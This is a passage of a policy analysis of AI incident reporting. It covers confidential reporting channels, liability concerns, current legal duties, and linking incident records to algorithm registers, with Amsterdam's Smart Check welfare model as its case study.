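The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is confidential rather than anonymous. Turri and Dzombak called it "confidential" but called their own proposal "anonymous," and in 2026 Turri described the channel as de-identified. The difference matters for AI because nobody can call back an anonymous reporter to ask which version of the model was running. Anonymity also hasn't been enough to bring in first-hand accounts. The AI Incident Database (AIID) already accepts anonymous submissions, and had 934 of them by Mengesha and colleagues' count, but it asks for a link to something already published, which an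 engineer with inside knowledge doesn't have.

Copying the ASRS has proved hard even in transport. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, since these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

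### Lawsuits over written records

McGregor, who founded the AIID on the model of aviation, now thinks product liability law explains much of the companies' silence. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that a company's written account of harm may help a lawyer suing that company, especially if it documents well what went wrong and why. Courts can order companies to hand over such documents. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 more lawsuits waiting on the outcome. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident".

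McGregor offers no figures on how often this fear stops a company from keeping records, and some companies may stay silent to protect their reputation or trade secrets. But the argument exposes a gap in the ASRS comparison, because ASRS protects pilots mainly from their regulator, while AI companies also worry about private lawsuits. A similar promise from a government agency would not be enough without some limit on how courts could use the reports. Such a limit could make it harder for people harmed by AI to win compensation, since they may need those documents as evidence.

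McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make a company's own products safer, but it would do little for anyone else's and wouldn't provide the shared memory of incidents that McGregor set out to build in 2018. Ezell and colleagues point out that when records stay inside a company, outsiders can't analyse them or hold the company accountable.

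McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because officials have decades of experience with lists such as CVE and companies see a benefit in sharing warnings about attacks. The non-profit MITRE already runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks such as tampering with a model, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Security incidents are probably the easiest place to begin, but they would leave out much of what the AIID records, such as Facebook's translation software turning "good morning" into "attack them", which didn't involve an attack on the software.

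### Combining several channels

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems are meant both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people stop volunteering information if it might lead to a fine. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and sending the reports to an independent body such as a government agency or professional association.

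The main argument for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting is that different people know about different incidents. A duty on companies can cover deaths and serious injuries, which are hard to hide and easier to define. Near misses are much more common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim say near-miss reporting should carry no punishment, which suits a voluntary channel for engineers. Members of the public would report harms that a company hasn't noticed or doesn't regard as harms, but they may not think to tell the government. When a European Commission poll asked consumers where they had reported problems with products, 81% named the retailer or service provider and only 10% a public authority. A citizen channel would miss many incidents unless the companies that run chatbots and other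 AI services passed on the complaints they receive.

Having several reporting channels leads to duplicate reports and confusion about which one to use. The US Coast Guard handles this with a single contact point that forwards reports of spills, rail accidents and other emergencies to the right agency. AI incident reporting could work the same way, although someone would still have to merge reports of the same event, as the AIID's editors do now.

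### What the law requires so far

Governments have begun to require incident reports, but mostly from a small group of companies and only to officials. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the European and American rules as of May 2026, and Wei and Heim describe China's.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | providers and deployers | serious incidents, to national authorities |
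| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | providers | serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | a handful of frontier developers | catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | a handful of frontier developers | much the same as in California |
| China's generative AI rules of 2023 | service providers | illegal content, to the government |

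The European duties are the broadest as written, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Mengesha and colleagues add that the definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and that no one has to combine or publish the reports. The American state laws don't require publication either.

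H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "hazard", "failure" and "safety incident" and set out a path to federal incident reporting. McGregor welcomed its voluntary starting points but expected a difficult political fight over the terms and thresholds.

The wrongful arrest over the mistranslated "good morning" shows that these rules fall well short of what Turri and Dzombak wanted. The state laws would not cover it because one arrest isn't a catastrophe. The European reporting duty would apply only if a social network's translation tool counted as high-risk, which seems unlikely, and even then the report would go to an authority that doesn't have to publish it. Developers of other translation software would still have to learn about the incident from the news.

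## Linking incidents to records made beforehand

An incident record usually starts with the harm, but the organisation running the system may have published a description of the system before then. Records made before any incident are *proactive documentation*, and those made afterwards are *retroactive documentation*. On the poster, Turri and Dzombak complained that existing databases "fail to make links" between the two and proposed a database that would. They expected it to help people monitor systems before an incident and to fill in more of the timeline after one.

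### Registers and catalogues

Governments publish registers to show the public how they use AI. The reference list of the 2023 paper includes the registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, US federal agencies' inventories of AI uses, and Algoritmos Públicos, a university's list of algorithms in Chilean public bodies. Campaigners and researchers publish catalogues of technology they consider controversial. The paper's examples are the Atlas of Surveillance, which maps the equipment of US police forces, the Panoptic Tracker, which follows facial recognition projects in India, and the Spanish group Eticas's register of algorithms with social effects.

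According to Turri's slides of May 2026, a government register typically gives a system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the techniques it uses and the parties responsible. The catalogues give location, sector and ethical concerns. Incident databases already record location and sector, so they have more to gain from the registers. For example, a register entry could show what data a system uses, which most incident databases have no field for. The catalogues are still useful because an outside group can list a system its operator would rather not mention.

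### What one entry holds

Amsterdam and Helsinki were the first cities in the world to set up public algorithm registers, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). Amsterdam's became part of the Dutch national register in January 2025. One of its entries describes Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, an automatic translation from Dutch, includes these fields:

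- **Publication category:** "Impactful algorithms"
- **Status:** "Out of use"
- **Begin date:** "Field not filled in."
- **End date:** "2023-09"
- **Impact assessment:** a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide
- **Data:** the applicant's citizen number, address, housing situation, assets, income and any earlier benefits
- **Human intervention:** one employee checks whether a flagged application is worth investigating, a second investigates it and a third makes the decision

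The entry also has a contact address and a long explanation of why the city wanted the system. This is far more than a news story would normally provide. But the "Technical design" field only repeats the advantages the city expected, such as more equal treatment of different groups. It doesn't specify what type of model Smart Check was, and the entry has no version number.

### Following Smart Check through its life

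Smart Check is a good test of the proposal because its history is unusually well documented. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. The table compares the register entry with the findings of their investigation, which appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

| Date | What happened | What the register entry contains |
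|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | A council of benefit recipients and advocates asked the city to stop the project | nothing |
| May 2022 | In a test, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as Westerners | nothing |
| By spring 2023 | The city gave some training examples more weight and others less, after which the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often | a claim of more equal treatment, but no mention of the reweighting |
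| Spring and summer 2023 | In a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, the model was no better than caseworkers, and more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals | the pilot's dates and procedure, but not its results |
| November 2023 | The city official in charge ended the pilot | "Out of use", with an end date two months earlier |

If the city had wrongly investigated a Dutch woman during the pilot and a newspaper had reported her complaint, someone at an incident database would know the city, the sector and the alleged harm. But they would struggle to apply the but-for test, because both a caseworker and the model reviewed each application.

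With a link to the register, they could also see which data the model used, who was supposed to check its advice, and that the city had tested it for bias. They would know what to ask for and whom to ask. They still wouldn't know that the city had reweighted the training data to correct an earlier bias in the opposite direction. The journalists did not establish that the reweighting caused the reversal, but it would be an obvious thing to investigate. An investigator would want to run the same applications through the versions of the model from before and after the change. The journalists could examine different versions only because the city released them in response to a public records request.

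The link would therefore have saved time and suggested questions, but the entry alone couldn't have explained the failure. The entry is a summary for citizens, and the evidence about causes is in the underlying files.

The city's remedy was to abandon the model and go back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The register entry still includes the claim that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process, even though someone edited the page in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended. A link from the register entry to a record of the pilot's failure would be at least as useful as a link from that record to the register, particularly to another city considering the same idea.

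In 2026 Turri also suggested that a database of systems could help people detect early warning signs. In Amsterdam, the council's letter and the first bias test contained such signs, but the register included neither document. The register doesn't make it easy to learn from comparable systems either. Its list of algorithms "similar" to Smart Check includes one that predicts damage from excavations and two that black out personal data in documents.

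### What it would take to make the link

The incident record and the register would need a shared identifier for the system. In aviation, every aircraft has a registration number, and accident reports include it. In the AI Incident Database, incident 101 is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved an algorithm at the tax authority, but two of its six reports are about a different system. One of them, Wired's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), describes a model that the city of Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to score welfare recipients. Accenture originally built that model, whereas the incident page lists the developer of the tax authority's system as unknown.

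The editors may have filed the two articles there as related reading. But a researcher who compiled a timeline from all six reports could easily attribute Rotterdam's model to the tax authority. If each report had to quote a system's register number, the mismatch would be obvious. Rotterdam's model had no number to quote, because the city introduced its register only after its auditors had criticised how it developed and used algorithms.

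An investigator would also need dates for each version of the system. The Dutch register shows when someone last changed an entry, not when someone last changed the model. Smart Check's entry is dated 2025, although the city stopped using the system in 2023. A useful log would record what changed in the model or its data and when, and keep earlier descriptions so that a reader could see the entry as it stood on the day of the incident.

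Someone would also have to be responsible for updating the entry, including after a failure, when there is least incentive to do so. Fixing a model can also overwrite the version that did the harm. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents partly addresses this, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. During an investigation, a provider may not make changes to the system that could affect the analysis without telling the authorities.

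### How complete the registers are

Linking an incident to a register only helps if the register includes the system involved. In May 2026 the Dutch Algorithm Register listed 1,432 algorithms, and the ministry in charge wants 1,600 by the end of the year. No one seems to know how many the government uses in total. Some entries are also incomplete. The entry for a model used to detect illegal subletting of social housing is in the "impactful" category, but its impact assessment field is blank. The ministry has asked government auditors to examine how consistently organisations fill in their entries.

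The US inventories are larger but harder to follow from year to year. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some agencies don't give their uses an identifier, and the government's combined lists for 2023 and 2024 left out the identifiers that did exist. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and paired just over 1,000 between 2024 and 2025, roughly half of the 2024 total. Some of the others had presumably ended, and some may only have changed names. An incident database can't reliably link to either of two entries if a researcher can't tell whether they describe the same system.

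Even the totals are uncertain. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports official figures showing a 105% rise in a year, whereas Brookings puts the rise at 69%, apparently because they started from different counts for 2024. NASA alone reported 425 uses, up about 2,260% according to the news site FedScoop, and it is hard to believe that all of these were new.

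The missing details are often the ones an investigator would want most. Agencies must describe how they tested and how they monitor any "high-impact" system, meaning one whose output is the principal basis for an important decision. They left out some of the required information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, and other agencies can leave out national security and research uses.

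The inventories also come out only once a year. The combined list for 2025 appeared in April 2026, after FedScoop reported that earlier internal deadlines had passed, one of them during a government shutdown. An agency could retrain a model in January, cause harm with it in February and not have to update the public description until the next inventory.

These registers cover only what governments use, which is their biggest gap. Most of the best-known incidents in the AIID involve companies' products, so even a complete register of government algorithms would not have included the Facebook software that mistranslated "good morning". The campaigners' catalogues cover some private technology, but mainly what the police or other public bodies have bought.

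### The EU database of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to solving this, because it requires private companies to register too. Before selling a stand-alone high-risk system, such as one for sorting job applications, the provider must enter it in an EU database and keep the entry up to date. The entry includes the system's purpose, the information it uses, its operating logic, a reference for tracing it, and whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it. This would supply the identifier and the person responsible for updates. But the Act doesn't require a version history or a list of incidents, and systems for policing and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

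None of this is compulsory yet, because the 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

The database could also have lost many of its entries. The Commission proposed to stop requiring companies to register systems that are used in sensitive fields but that their providers judge not to be high-risk. That proposal failed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), although companies will be required to give less information about these systems. Registration matters for incident investigations because a provider can misjudge the risk, and an unregistered system might have no public record at all.

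The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft template for the reports that providers will have to file. It starts with a reference number that the authority gives the incident. If a report also included the system's number in the EU database, an official could match the report to the system's database entry. The public still couldn't, because the reports may stay unpublished and the database has no field linking to incidents.

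The Commission already expects companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to prepare for incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered, and easily lost or overwritten before the company notices anything wrong. Companies should therefore track the relevant information continuously and keep it for at least five years. After an incident, they report the model involved, the chain of events, the contributing factors and any related pattern of near misses. This is much the same idea as Turri and Dzombak's, with better evidence than a public register would hold, but outsiders can't see how the incident reports relate to the earlier records.

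No one appears to have built the public link that Turri and Dzombak proposed in 2022. Turri's slides of May 2026 still listed it as an "opportunity" and gave no working example. In a modest version, the AIID could add an optional field for a system's register entry, and the Dutch register could add one for incident numbers. This wouldn't need a new database or law, but it would help only with the small share of incidents that involve a registered government system.
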